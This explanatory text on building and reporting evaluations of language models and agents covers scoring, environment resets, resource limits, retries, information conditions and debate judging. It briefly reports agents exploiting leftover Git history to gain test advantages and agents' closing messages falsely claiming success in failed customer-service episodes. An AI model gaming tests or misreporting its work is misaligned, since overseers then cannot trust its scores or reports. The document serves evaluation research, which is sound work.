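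clembench therefore reports two figures for each game. Played is the percentage of episodes that were not aborted, and Quality is the average score on those episodes. The overall clemscore multiplies their averages:

clemscore = (average Played ÷ 100) × average Quality

It is not always clear whether an episode counts as lost or aborted. Under Taboo's prompt, a describer who uses a forbidden word loses the game, but the 2023 paper's definition of an abort covers any failure to follow the rules. For one game on its own, the label doesn't change the product of the Played rate and Quality. If a model starts n episodes, completes m of them and earns S points in total, its Played rate is m/n and its Quality is S/m, so the product is S/n regardless of m. S is also the same under either label, because using a forbidden word earns no points.

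The label can matter when several games are combined, because clemscore averages Played and Quality separately before multiplying them. Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, completed only 3 of 59 Taboo episodes, but the guesser found the word at the first attempt in all three. Its Taboo Quality was therefore 100, higher than GPT-4's 76, and this score had the same weight in the Quality average as one from a full set of episodes would have had. Over all seven games in that version, Vicuna's average Played was 13.6% and its average Quality, which leaves out games in which every episode was aborted, was 31.3. These give a clemscore of 4.2. Dividing the points in each game by all the episodes started, and then averaging over the seven games, gives 1.2 instead.

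### How the two failures change a ranking

Horst and colleagues found a larger reversal when they trained Llama-3.1-70B to play these games. They first trained it to imitate successful episodes. They then tried two further methods that show the model a better and a worse example, one using whole dialogues and the other single turns. The table gives the results on new instances of the games used in training.

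| Version of Llama-3.1-70B | Played (%) | Quality | clemscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.6 | 57.7 | 37.2 |
| Imitation | 81.6 | 65.7 | 53.6 |
| Imitation, then pairs of dialogues | 52.4 | 70.4 | 36.9 |
| Imitation, then pairs of turns | 67.6 | 57.2 | 38.7 |

The version trained on pairs of dialogues has the highest Quality and the lowest clemscore. It plays well when it finishes a game, but nearly half its episodes end in an abort. A developer who wanted a good game partner might still choose this version and repair the formatting with other software. A developer who had to use a model without such repairs would be better off with the imitation version.

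Quality is hard to compare when Played differs this much, because the two versions completed different sets of episodes. Instances that are easier to complete without a mistake may also be easier to win, in which case a model that aborts the hard ones gets a higher Quality score without playing any better. One remedy is to compare the models on the instances that both completed, and to report how many there were.

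More recent results come from the LM Playschool Challenge, a 2026 competition to train language models on clembench games. Huq and Madhyastha entered a version of Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, and measured it after each stage of training. Before training, it completed 29% of episodes with an average Quality of 42. After training to imitate successful games, it completed 86% with a Quality of 53. Training on individual turns, and then adding a small set of examples that a larger model had rated or deliberately made worse, raised Quality to 69, while the share of completed episodes slipped to 83%. Over all the stages, the clemscore rose from 12 to 57. Much of the model's early trouble was in completing episodes at all, which a single score for winning would have hidden.

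The two figures moved in opposite directions in *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (Li, 2026). Li trained the same small model, with extra practice on Wordle, and the organisers tested it on games it had never seen. The share of games it finished (Played) fell from 35.2% to 33.1%, but its score on those games (Quality) rose from 10.6 to 23.8, so the clemscore roughly doubled, from 3.7 to 7.9. The improvement was narrow, since three unseen variants of Wordle accounted for 82.5% of the gains.

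In the organisers' final evaluation, the untrained Qwen3.5 models scored 10.7 at 2 billion parameters, 26.7 at 4 billion, 31.9 at 9 billion and 60.3 at 27 billion on the public set. The best competition entry, a trained 9-billion-parameter model, reached 53.4. No entry beat the untrained 27-billion-parameter model on the public set or the hidden ones. Differences of a few points mean little. On the smaller development set, the untrained 2-billion-parameter model scored 13.1 in the organisers' run and 11.9 when Huq and Madhyastha ran it. Li warns that this set has only one or two episodes for each combination of game and experiment.

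Larger models do better. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini had the best clemscore on the public leaderboard, at 70. Schlangen and colleagues give that model an average Quality of 82 on four games, compared with 87 for human players. People scored highest at picking out a described picture (100) and lowest at Wordle (72). This published comparison is now old, so we can infer little from it about models released in late 2026.

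Aborts arguably measure obedience to an arbitrary format, since a human guesser would ignore an opening such as "Sure, here is my clue". Chalamalasetti and colleagues acknowledge that their parser rejects even slight variations, but they prefer this to a parser that has to interpret content. The clembench project page, *Systematic Evaluation of Chat-Optimized Language Models as Conversational Agents*, also presents following fine-grained instructions as part of what the clemscore measures. This is reasonable for software agents, whose badly formatted commands may also fail in practice, but less convincing as a measure of how well a model converses with people.

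### A language model as the controller

A controller that is itself a language model can handle a clue with a polite opening. Google DeepMind's Concordia, a software library for simulating groups of agents, takes this approach. Its controller is modeled on the game master in tabletop role-playing games, who describes the world and decides what happens when the players act. Participants can write in plain language what they want to do. The game master, with the help of a language model, decides whether the attempt succeeds and what each participant then observes.

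If the seller in the bicycle test makes a final offer of "75, and I'll include a good lock", a controller that accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 200 has to reject it. A model-based game master could accept the offer and tell the buyer about the lock. This kind of game master suits experiments on what participants do when nobody has listed their options in advance, such as how a group of villagers responds to a flood, because nobody could write code for every possible response.

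However, the lock causes trouble later because the scoring rule counts only the price. If the game master decides that the lock is worth 10 points to the buyer, it changes what the two sides are bargaining over. In another episode, it might decide that the lock is worth 5 points, or that the seller has no lock to give, so two sellers who made the same offer would be playing different games.

A model-based controller can also lose track of an earlier offer, reveal a private limit while describing a scene, or accept an impossible action because the participant described it confidently. Small error rates add up over an episode. If a game master made the right decision 98% of the time and its errors were independent, it would have a 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, chance of making at least one error over ten decisions. Errors may also favour one participant. For example, a game master might more easily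 follow actions written in the style of its own model family, and averaging over more episodes would not remove that advantage.

Programmed controllers also make mistakes, as the "pleasing" clue suggests, but they repeat the same mistake whenever the state and move are the same. A researcher who finds the fault can correct the code and rerun the recorded moves to see which decisions change. With a model-based controller, the researcher can submit the same recorded action many times and count how often the decision changes, then have people check a sample of the decisions that stayed the same, since these may still be wrong.

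| | Programmed controller | Model-based controller |
|---|---|---|
| Moves it can handle | Those its programmer foresaw | Free descriptions of almost any action |
| The same move in the same state | Always gets the same decision | May get different decisions |
| Typical failure | Rejects a sensible move, or misses a breach nobody coded for | Misjudges a move, loses track of the state or reveals a secret |
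| How to check it | Read and test the code | Repeat decisions and compare them with people's |

Researchers can split the controller's decisions between a model and ordinary code. Concordia's users build a game master from components, some of which can be code that tracks money or calculates scores. In the bicycle test, a model could read "let's call it 75, then" and propose the move "offer 75", while code checks the number, updates the state and awards the points. Harnesses for the board game Diplomacy can divide the work similarly, letting players negotiate freely while code applies the rules for moving their armies.

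When a controller combines a program with a model that extracts moves from participants' messages, the record should contain both the original words and the extracted move. Otherwise a misreading by the controller would look like a bad decision by the participant. The program should also keep the state in its own memory, where the model can't accidentally rewrite it. The model then has less to do, but it can still make mistakes, such as turning "75 or 80" into an offer of 75 when it should have asked which number the seller meant.

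### Agents built in different frameworks

clembench tests models without tools or other agent software around them, so its controller can send text and wait for text. Agents are harder to connect. Developers build them in frameworks such as LangGraph and smolagents, which have their own ways of starting an agent, storing its messages and calling its tools. A controller written for one framework can't necessarily run an agent built in another.

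MASEval, an open-source library for evaluating systems of one or more agents, deals with this by keeping the experiment separate from the agents under test. The evaluation code sets up the task and its environment, runs the agents, collects their messages and scores the result. A small piece of code called an adapter connects each agent to the evaluation code. In the loop above, only the line with `call` would change. To test a seller built in LangGraph against one built in smolagents, the researcher writes two adapters and leaves the bicycle, the price limits and the scoring unchanged.

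The participant is then the whole agent, including its scaffold. A team of agents can also enter as a single participant, such as the seller, and talk among themselves before naming a price. The controller doesn't have to manage that conversation, but the adapter has to pass on a record of it if researchers want to know how the team reached its offer.

The adapters need testing as well. Like a scaffold, an adapter can lose the private instruction about the floor. It can also return an agent's draft instead of its final offer. A simple check is to connect a scripted seller, with fixed replies and a known result, through each adapter. The score should be the same through both, and the script should receive the same text the controller sent.

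## How are the task, tools and limits kept the same across runs?

To repeat the bicycle test, the harness only has to clear two message histories and reload two price limits. Agents with tools leave more behind. A coding agent edits files, installs packages and starts programs that may still be running after it stops, and a customer-service agent changes records in a database. If any of these changes remain when the next episode begins, the next participant takes a different test. Harnesses therefore usually start every episode from a fresh copy of a stored environment and delete the copy afterwards.

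### What the harness has to restore

Data left over from earlier runs can make a test easier. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the Git history, a record of past versions of code, left by earlier trials.

Leftover work from an earlier run can also make a task harder. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected coding attempts that three models had submitted as finished but that failed hidden tests. Five other models then tried the same tasks both from a clean start and from these failed attempts, with the same instructions, tests and limits. On the larger of two task sets, all five did worse from the failed attempts, by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points. The ranking also changed. GLM-5.3-Flash beat Qwen-3.8-Flash from a clean start, with 69% against 51%, but lost from the failed attempts, with 15% against 31%. Most of the inherited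 work was nearly right, and the models tended to accept it without checking it against the request. The study used only failed attempts, whereas a harness that doesn't clear earlier work would leave a mixture of good and bad ones, so scores could move either way.

Restoring a saved attempt may require restoring live processes as well as files. Li's team had to store both because some of their saved attempts included virtual machines that were still running.

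Software and websites also change between runs. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. They repaired 28, including 12 that had broken because a package, a public web service or a page had changed since the release. They removed the outside dependency or pinned it to one version. They also rerun a known correct solution, because if that fails, the environment has probably changed. Researchers should try a deliberately wrong solution too, since a broken environment can make a test too lenient. In one Terminal-Bench task, the grading program had lost the material it needed for comparison and accepted bad outputs. The average pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair.

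An agent with open network access may find the answers online. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor sealed the Git history and restricted internet access. Part of that drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

The harness has to control the clock whenever a task mentions a date. If a customer asks for a flight "next Friday" and the flight database covers one week in May, the harness has to set the date to that week in every episode. It also has to fix the random seed when the environment makes random choices, such as which web request will fail. The seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, so the same seed produces the same failures.

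A seed for the environment doesn't fix the model's replies, though. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of three models on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Scores based on one run per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. Researchers therefore still need several runs per task, even if the harness resets the environment carefully.

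### Reading the result from the environment

When an episode ends, the harness itself should save the final state and pass it to a scorer that the agent can't reach. In *InfoOrgBench*, Ou, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked agents to sort scattered records into folders. Their harness captured the final files from outside the agent, and a program compared the folders with a hidden reference. If any record was missing, duplicated or altered, the output scored zero. The program ignored what the agents wrote about their work, so it could score nine models in five scaffolds by the same rule. Saved outputs also let researchers check the scoring later. When Ou's team rescored the outputs of 17 model-and-scaffold pairs, they reproduced every published task score.

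Agents' own reports are a poor substitute for checking the database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service episodes from τ2-bench. In 36% of them, the agent's closing message claimed a success that the database contradicted. This happened in 45% of failed airline episodes and 47% of failed retail episodes, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated user can also act on the system and see whether a fix worked. Advani identified the claims with search patterns, which matched human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

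Relying on a model judge instead of the agent's own claim of success didn't help much. Advani tried five judge models with five kinds of prompt, and none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges gave too much weight to confident closing messages.

A scorer that reads the final state can also grade an agent that never got to report. In Buchanan and colleagues' data, 11.8% of the episodes that ran out of time still passed.

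A scorer that stays the same across runs can still be wrong in every one. In 16 of the 28 repaired Terminal-Bench tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. After repairs that centred on the tests, the average pass rate on five tasks rose from 15% or less to over 50%, because the old tests had been rejecting valid solutions. Such errors skew comparisons between models, because only models that can solve the task lose points. The ranking of the 19 agents hardly changed overall after the repairs, but Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code climbed three places.

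### Equal steps, tokens, time or money

Every long test needs a limit, and each kind of limit suits some models better than others. Suppose a workspace contains many small faults, and a model earns one point for each fault it repairs before the limit. Four models can all repair every fault. Model A writes long scripts that do a lot in each step (one call to the model), B writes very little, C runs on fast hardware, and D is slow but cheap.

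| Model | Resources per repair | Points in 40 steps | In 40,000 tokens | In 10 minutes | For 40 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 steps, 8,000 tokens, 60 seconds, 8 cents | **20** | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 8 steps, 2,000 tokens, 75 seconds, 5 cents | 5 | **20** | 8 | 8 |
| C | 5 steps, 5,000 tokens, 30 seconds, 4 cents | 8 | 8 | **20** | 10 |
| D | 4 steps, 4,000 tokens, 120 seconds, 2 cents | 10 | 10 | 5 | **20** |

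Each model makes the most repairs under one of the limits, although none is better than the others at repairing faults. The cost column also depends on providers' prices. If D's provider tripled its price, D would make 6 repairs for 40 cents and C would make the most, with 10.

Real prices are more complicated than one rate per token. *TraceBench* (2026) computes the cost of an episode in dollars as

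cost = [(P − H) × p₁ + H × p₂ + O × p₃] ÷ 1,000,000

where P is the number of tokens sent to the model, H is the part of P that the provider had stored from earlier calls, and O is the number of tokens the model wrote. The three prices, per million tokens, are for new input, stored input and output. Because the history goes out again with every call, a model that takes many small steps can have a high P even if it writes little.

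Real models differ in the same way. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 146 problems in biological data analysis. Grok-4 averaged 9.9 steps per problem at a cost of 5 cents, while Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 2.8 steps at a cost of 14 cents. A tight limit on steps would therefore have hurt Grok-4 more, while a tight limit on spending would have hurt Opus more. Some runs fail even with a generous limit. The two Grok models reached the 100-step limit 119 times and failed each time.

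Changing the token limit can reverse a ranking of models. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open models with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens per answer and counted answers cut off by the limit as wrong. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62% to 49% at 256 tokens, but GPT-OSS led from 512 tokens upwards. On harder mathematics problems at 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS led when all problems counted, a measure that favours models that finish within the limit. Qwen-3 32B led on the problems that all four models finished, but that comparison leaves out problems that took any model too long. The models and limits are small by 2026 standards, so the exact crossing points are weak evidence about current systems.

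A time limit covers the tools as well as the model. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), running tools took 54 to 73% of the time for every model tested, so the limit mostly restricted how much code an agent could run. In Buchanan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard scaffold, but most of the gap disappeared when both had up to 32 times as much time.

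If a test is meant to choose a model for a service that must answer within a minute, a time limit is the natural choice. When there's no such practical reason, I think researchers should report results at several limits. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rates each system at a range of token budgets, producing a curve for each. Where only one limit is practical, a report should still state how much of the other resources each system used. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) compares methods with equal numbers of steps in a simulator, but also reports model calls and tokens, because a method that searches through possible moves calls the model more often per step.

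### When more memory changes the task

Memory and processor limits are easier to overlook. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) examines why the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Terminal-Bench recommends how much memory and processing power to give each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed exactly that amount and shut down any container (the closed-off environment an agent works in) that exceeded it, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed it briefly.

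Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no cap. The share of runs lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% at 1x to 2.1% at 3x and 0.5% without a cap. But success rates didn't change measurably between 1x and 3x (p = 0.40), because most of the runs that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway.

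Above 3x, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points, so fewer crashes can't account for the whole gain. Agents could also use approaches that the tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. In one task, some models start by installing a standard set of data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution, but a model that programs the mathematics from scratch can succeed. The uncapped setting scored 6 points above 1x overall (p < 0.01).

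The change at 3x is specific to this benchmark. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the RAM raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in its other models but did not rigorously test other companies' models.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher maximum, close enough together that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. This rule depends partly on sample size, since a small study will find no significant difference even when the two levels are far apart. When a task's resources were too tight, Buchanan and colleagues instead raised them to at least 1.5 times what the known solution and the tests needed. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

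### Whose failure is it?

Suppose a model solves 60% of its tasks when nothing breaks, and a faulty server ends 10% of its episodes at random. If the harness counts those episodes as failures, the model scores 54% and ranks below a rival that scores 57% on a reliable server. If the harness leaves them out, the model scores 60% and ranks above the rival. Leaving them out is fair only if the faults are random. Long episodes are more likely to hit a fault and are often harder, so excluding the interrupted episodes can raise the score. It's usually better to rerun an episode when the fault clearly came from outside the agent.

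Papers differ in how they handle failed runs. *PAST-Bench* (2026) gives a crashed or timed-out episode zero and doesn't rerun it. It also lets each scaffold keep its own rules for retrying failed model calls, so the same brief outage could ruin an episode in one scaffold but not in another. *Group of Skills* (2026) leaves out infrastructure failures but counts timeouts as failures.

Agents cause some crashes themselves. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer systems, retries a run if a fault occurs before the agent starts work. After that point, it scores whatever the agent leaves behind, so an agent that cuts off its own network connection can't get a second attempt.

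The harness also needs a rule for malformed output. clembench ends the episode, while *HippoCamp* (2026) reruns the task after an unreadable answer, an empty one or a timeout, but not after a wrong answer. If a model answers correctly 60% of the time and unreadably 30% of the time, it scores 60% with one attempt. If the harness reruns the task until the answer is readable, the model scores 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 86%. That may be the right figure for a product that would retry anyway, but it hides how often the model gives unreadable answers. Sometimes the harness is at fault, for example if it strips out a closing tag that the provider added and then rejects the answer as unreadable. The raw reply in the record shows whether the model or the harness caused the failure.

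*EffGen* (2026) retries failed tool calls up to three times with growing delays, then shows the agent the error message. This works for a search but is risky for a refund, because the database may have made the payment even though its confirmation got lost. An automatic retry would then pay the customer twice, and the scorer would count the second payment as the agent's mistake. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) therefore retries temporary connection errors but never automatically repeats an action with consequences. It also reports that 2,062 of 2,073 planned episodes in its additional experiments received a score. By contrast, Buchanan and colleagues had to leave out about 27% of their trials from one analysis because of infrastructure errors.

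### One model, many settings and providers

Even a multiple-choice test leaves many settings open. In *Why benchmarking is hard* (December 2025), Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, compared how four popular evaluation libraries run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The libraries differed in how they worded the instructions, whether they included a system message, and whether their default temperature was 0, 0.5 or 1.

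When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Six points is about 12 questions, and the differences were not statistically significant. Repeating the same setup produced a similar spread, so one run can't separate two models that are a few points apart. Epoch found larger effects in agent tests, particularly from the choice of scaffold.

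The choice of provider, the company that hosts the model, mattered much more. Epoch ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and averaged four runs for each. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that scores for one of these models, GLM-4.6, ranged from around 80% to below 40% across 15 providers.

Much of this spread came from faults in how providers served the models. Some providers refused requests when they received too many, or returned empty or incomplete answers. Others cut answers off at a lower token limit than they advertised. With gpt-oss, one provider never received the setting for how long the model should reason, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high. Results also depended on the route to the provider. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on Fireworks when Epoch called Fireworks directly, but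 Epoch got refused requests and incomplete answers when it went through the intermediary OpenRouter.

Epoch retried each failed question up to three times and then marked it wrong, so these faults lowered the scores. That policy makes sense for a test of providers, but for its published model scores Epoch normally makes sure that no errors remain. Some of the low scores would probably have been higher if Epoch had done that here, although an answer that a provider silently cuts short may not register as an error.

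### What a report has to state

To repeat a run, another team needs at least the following.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Task | Benchmark version, exact revision of the task files, and any tasks left out |
| Environment | Stored image, software versions, starting data, network access, date and random seeds |
| Model | Exact version, provider, any intermediary, interface and dates of the runs |
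| Instructions and settings | Full prompts, temperature, reasoning setting and maximum answer length |
| Scaffold | Name, version, tools and changed settings |
| Limits | Steps, tokens, time and money; guaranteed and maximum memory and processing power |
| Errors | What counts as malformed, how often each kind of failure is retried, and whether a crashed episode is rerun, left out or scored zero |
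| Scoring | The scorer's code and the part of the final state it reads |
| Counts | Episodes planned, run and scored, repeats per task, and the spread between them |

Leaving out tasks can affect a score as much as changing the settings. According to Epoch, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score 67% if the missing 23 counted as failures.

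Few evaluators publish everything in the table. Epoch AI names its evaluation framework, uses each model's default temperature and an empty system message, and publishes task code that it says is extremely close to what it ran. When it described this setup, it planned to link each result to the exact revision of the code but had not yet done so. It also keeps the prompt, response and score for every question, so anyone with those records can still check the scoring after a provider withdraws a model and nobody can repeat the run.

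## What changes when participants are told different things?

Once the task, tools and limits are the same in every run, a researcher can change what each participant knows and see the effect. In the bicycle test, the researcher decides who receives the seller's floor of 60, who receives the buyer's ceiling of 100, and who learns that the other side has seen these figures.

### Private, public and common knowledge

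Information is private if the harness shows it to only one participant, and public if it shows it to everyone. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that, and so on. Suppose the seller's floor is 60, and the harness sends both sides' price limits to the buyer and the seller in separate messages, without telling either that the other has received them. The seller may still claim that its floor is 75, because it doesn't know that the buyer has seen the real figure. If the harness instead gives both limits in one announcement and says that both sides are reading it, the seller has no reason to make that claim.

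| Condition | Seller sees | Buyer sees | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private limits | 60 | 100 | Whether they find a price when neither knows that one exists, and how they bluff |
| Common knowledge | 60, 100 and the announcement | 60, 100 and the announcement | How they divide 40 points that both can see |
| Informed buyer | 60 | 60 and 100 | Whether the buyer exploits its knowledge, hides it or shares it |

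A failed sale is hard to interpret when the limits are private. A seller that asks for 95 and a buyer that bids 65 may both reasonably conclude that no price suits them both. They can't make that mistake when the limits are common knowledge, so a failed sale then points to disagreement over how to split the gain or to poor reasoning. The seller makes the final offer and could ask for 99. A buyer that cared only about points would accept, because it would gain 1.

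The third condition differs from the first only by one number shown to the buyer. If the average price falls from 80 to 68, knowing that number lowered the average price by 12 points. The comparison works only if the seller doesn't know that the buyer has the number. A seller that knew might concede sooner, and the 12-point drop would then include the effect of its reaction.

Extra information can also change how often participants break the rules. In *GameEval* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a questioner had to find a secret word by questioning an answerer, who in some games opened with a description of the word. ChatGPT succeeded in 53% of games with the description and 41% without. But the answerer was not allowed to say the word, and giving a description was another chance to do so. This error ended 23% of ChatGPT's games with the description and 5% without.

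### One instruction in several pieces

A harness can also vary when a participant receives the same information. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of about 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces they call shards. One instruction asks how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first shard asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other four mention his sister, how fast he makes snowballs, the target of 60 and the melting. GPT-4o proposed and checked the splits, and the researchers reviewed and edited them.

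The researchers then delivered the pieces in different ways. The table gives the average scores of two models on four of the tasks.

| Condition | What the model receives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | The original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| CONCAT | All the shards as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| SHARDED | At most one new shard per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
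| RECAP | As SHARDED, then a last message with every shard | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| SNOWBALL | One new shard per message, with all earlier ones repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

In SHARDED, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It holds all the shards, picks the one that best fits the conversation and lightly rewords it. Nobody tells the model under test that more information will follow. The harness scores each answer the model attempts and ends the conversation when one is right or the shards run out. SHARDED therefore allows several attempts and counts the best, while FULL and CONCAT allow only one.

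The main experiment tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED. The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing commands for other software, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. Ten runs of each instruction produced more than 200,000 conversations in total. Every model did worse on every task in SHARDED than in FULL. On average, scores were 39% lower than FULL in SHARDED and 5% lower in CONCAT.

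### Why the pieces also have to arrive together

Splitting an instruction changes its wording as well as its timing, and a careless split could lose a detail. CONCAT separates the two effects. On the database task, GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 in FULL, 86.5 in CONCAT and 46.0 in SHARDED. The score fell 6.5 points from FULL to CONCAT, where only the wording and layout change. It fell another 40.5 points from CONCAT to SHARDED, where the wording stays nearly the same but the information arrives gradually.

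The two effects can even have opposite signs. *SCB* (2026) applied the three conditions to models that converse in speech. GPT-4o Realtime scored 70.0% in FULL, 81.6% in CONCAT and 76.6% in SHARDED, so the new wording raised its score by 11.6 points and the gradual release lowered it by 5.0. Without the CONCAT score, the gradual release would have seemed to help.

CONCAT can also screen out bad splits. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, requires the average CONCAT score without documents to be at least 80% of the FULL score.

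The separation isn't perfect, because the simulated user rewords each shard again in SHARDED. Laban and colleagues read several hundred conversations to check for errors by the simulated user and the scoring components. They found errors in fewer than 5% of conversations, and errors that hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%. These errors are far too few to explain the drop.

### What goes wrong in the conversation

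The snowball problem shows how answering too early leads to errors. A model that knows how fast Jay makes snowballs and how many he wants, but not that some melt, will answer three hours. The right answer is five, because he makes 20 snowballs an hour but loses 8 to melting. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and later relied too heavily on their own wrong attempts.

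The RECAP scores support this explanation. RECAP's last message contains every shard, as CONCAT's does, yet RECAP closed only about half of the gap between SHARDED and CONCAT. RECAP differs from CONCAT because a conversation precedes that message. Laban and colleagues add in the version of the paper published in 2026 that the message also included a statement that the model's earlier solutions were wrong. A hint at the start that the user might supply the request in stages raised scores by only about 1%.

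Multiple turns alone don't cause the drop. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document into English about as well when they received it two sentences at a time as when they received it whole. A new sentence leaves the earlier translation intact, whereas the detail about melting changes the entire snowball calculation.

Laban and colleagues also measured how much scores varied over the ten runs of an instruction. They call the 90th percentile score "aptitude" and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles "unreliability". Aptitude fell by 16% on average from FULL to SHARDED, and unreliability rose by 112%. The names can mislead, because on a task scored only as right or wrong, a model that succeeds in six of ten runs gets the best possible aptitude and the worst possible unreliability. The figures mean that many of the new failures occurred on instructions that the same model solved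 in other runs.

Lowering the temperature didn't remove this variation, since one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. With GPT-4o and the simulated user both at temperature 0, unreliability was still about 30 points in SHARDED, compared with 3 in FULL.

### Newer models and a passive user

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on the Python task.

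In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found larger losses on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking fell from 94.7% in FULL to 60.8% in SHARDED. GPT-5.2 fell from 92.7% (or 91%, the average of its four published task scores) to 48.5%, below the much older GPT-4o-mini at 53.6%. The team put the shards in a logical order, so a jumbled order can't explain the drop.

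Liu and colleagues attribute the problem more to the simulated user than to the models. The simulated user never objects to a wrong answer and supplies the next piece of information, which a model may treat as approval. When they had another model rewrite the conversation as one complete request, GPT-5.2's score recovered to 72.6%. A memory system that retrieved facts from earlier turns hardly helped GPT-4o-mini (56.5%), which suggests that forgetting isn't the main problem.

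They also argue that larger models and better training can't close the gap, because the user has left out information that no model can recover. That is true halfway through a conversation, but by the last turn the user has revealed every shard, and models do well in CONCAT with the same shards. Training also seems to help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to handle delayed information and concludes that the failure is "largely closeable", although its test sets have only about 100 instructions per task.

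Researchers disagree about whether the simulation overstates or understates the problem. A real user who reads "three hours" may object at once, which would make the measured drop too large. But real users also change their minds, give up or never supply a crucial detail, whereas the simulated user eventually reveals everything. Laban and colleagues therefore think their figures underestimate the problem, and they call the experiment a "controlled underspecification stress test". *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated conversations with about 1,000 real ones and found that simulated users cause too little friction, which could make evaluations too optimistic. The experiments are better evidence that late information harms models' answers than of how often ordinary users encounter the problem.

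The shards can also be faulty. For *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), eight people audited 504 generated conversations, each with a list of details the model supposedly needs before answering. The lists often included details that only confirmed what anyone would assume. With such a list, a harness would label a sound early answer as premature. After repairs and deletions, 423 conversations remained.

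Tests that use different requests at different turns isolate the effect of delay less well. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. *ToolTurns* doesn't attribute this difference to the conversation, because the follow-ups were separate tasks and the judge didn't see the tool results from earlier tasks.

### A judge who can't see the text

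In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) studied whether a weaker judge can supervise stronger models. They imitated the difference in strength by giving the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. Each text was a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens, with a hard comprehension question, the correct answer and a tempting wrong one.

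Two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge then chose between the answers. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model. The researchers capped both kinds of transcript at 900 words so that debate wouldn't have an advantage from longer transcripts. They also had model judges read every debate twice, once with the debaters in each order.

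Debaters could reveal a little of the hidden story by quoting it. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly, and the judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

The best model judge, GPT-4-Turbo, scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading. In an earlier study, people who had the text scored 89%. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

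The first row is also a check that the gap is real. A harness can keep the stories out of the model judge's prompt, but the judge might still know them from its training. If it did, it should have scored above 50% without any help.

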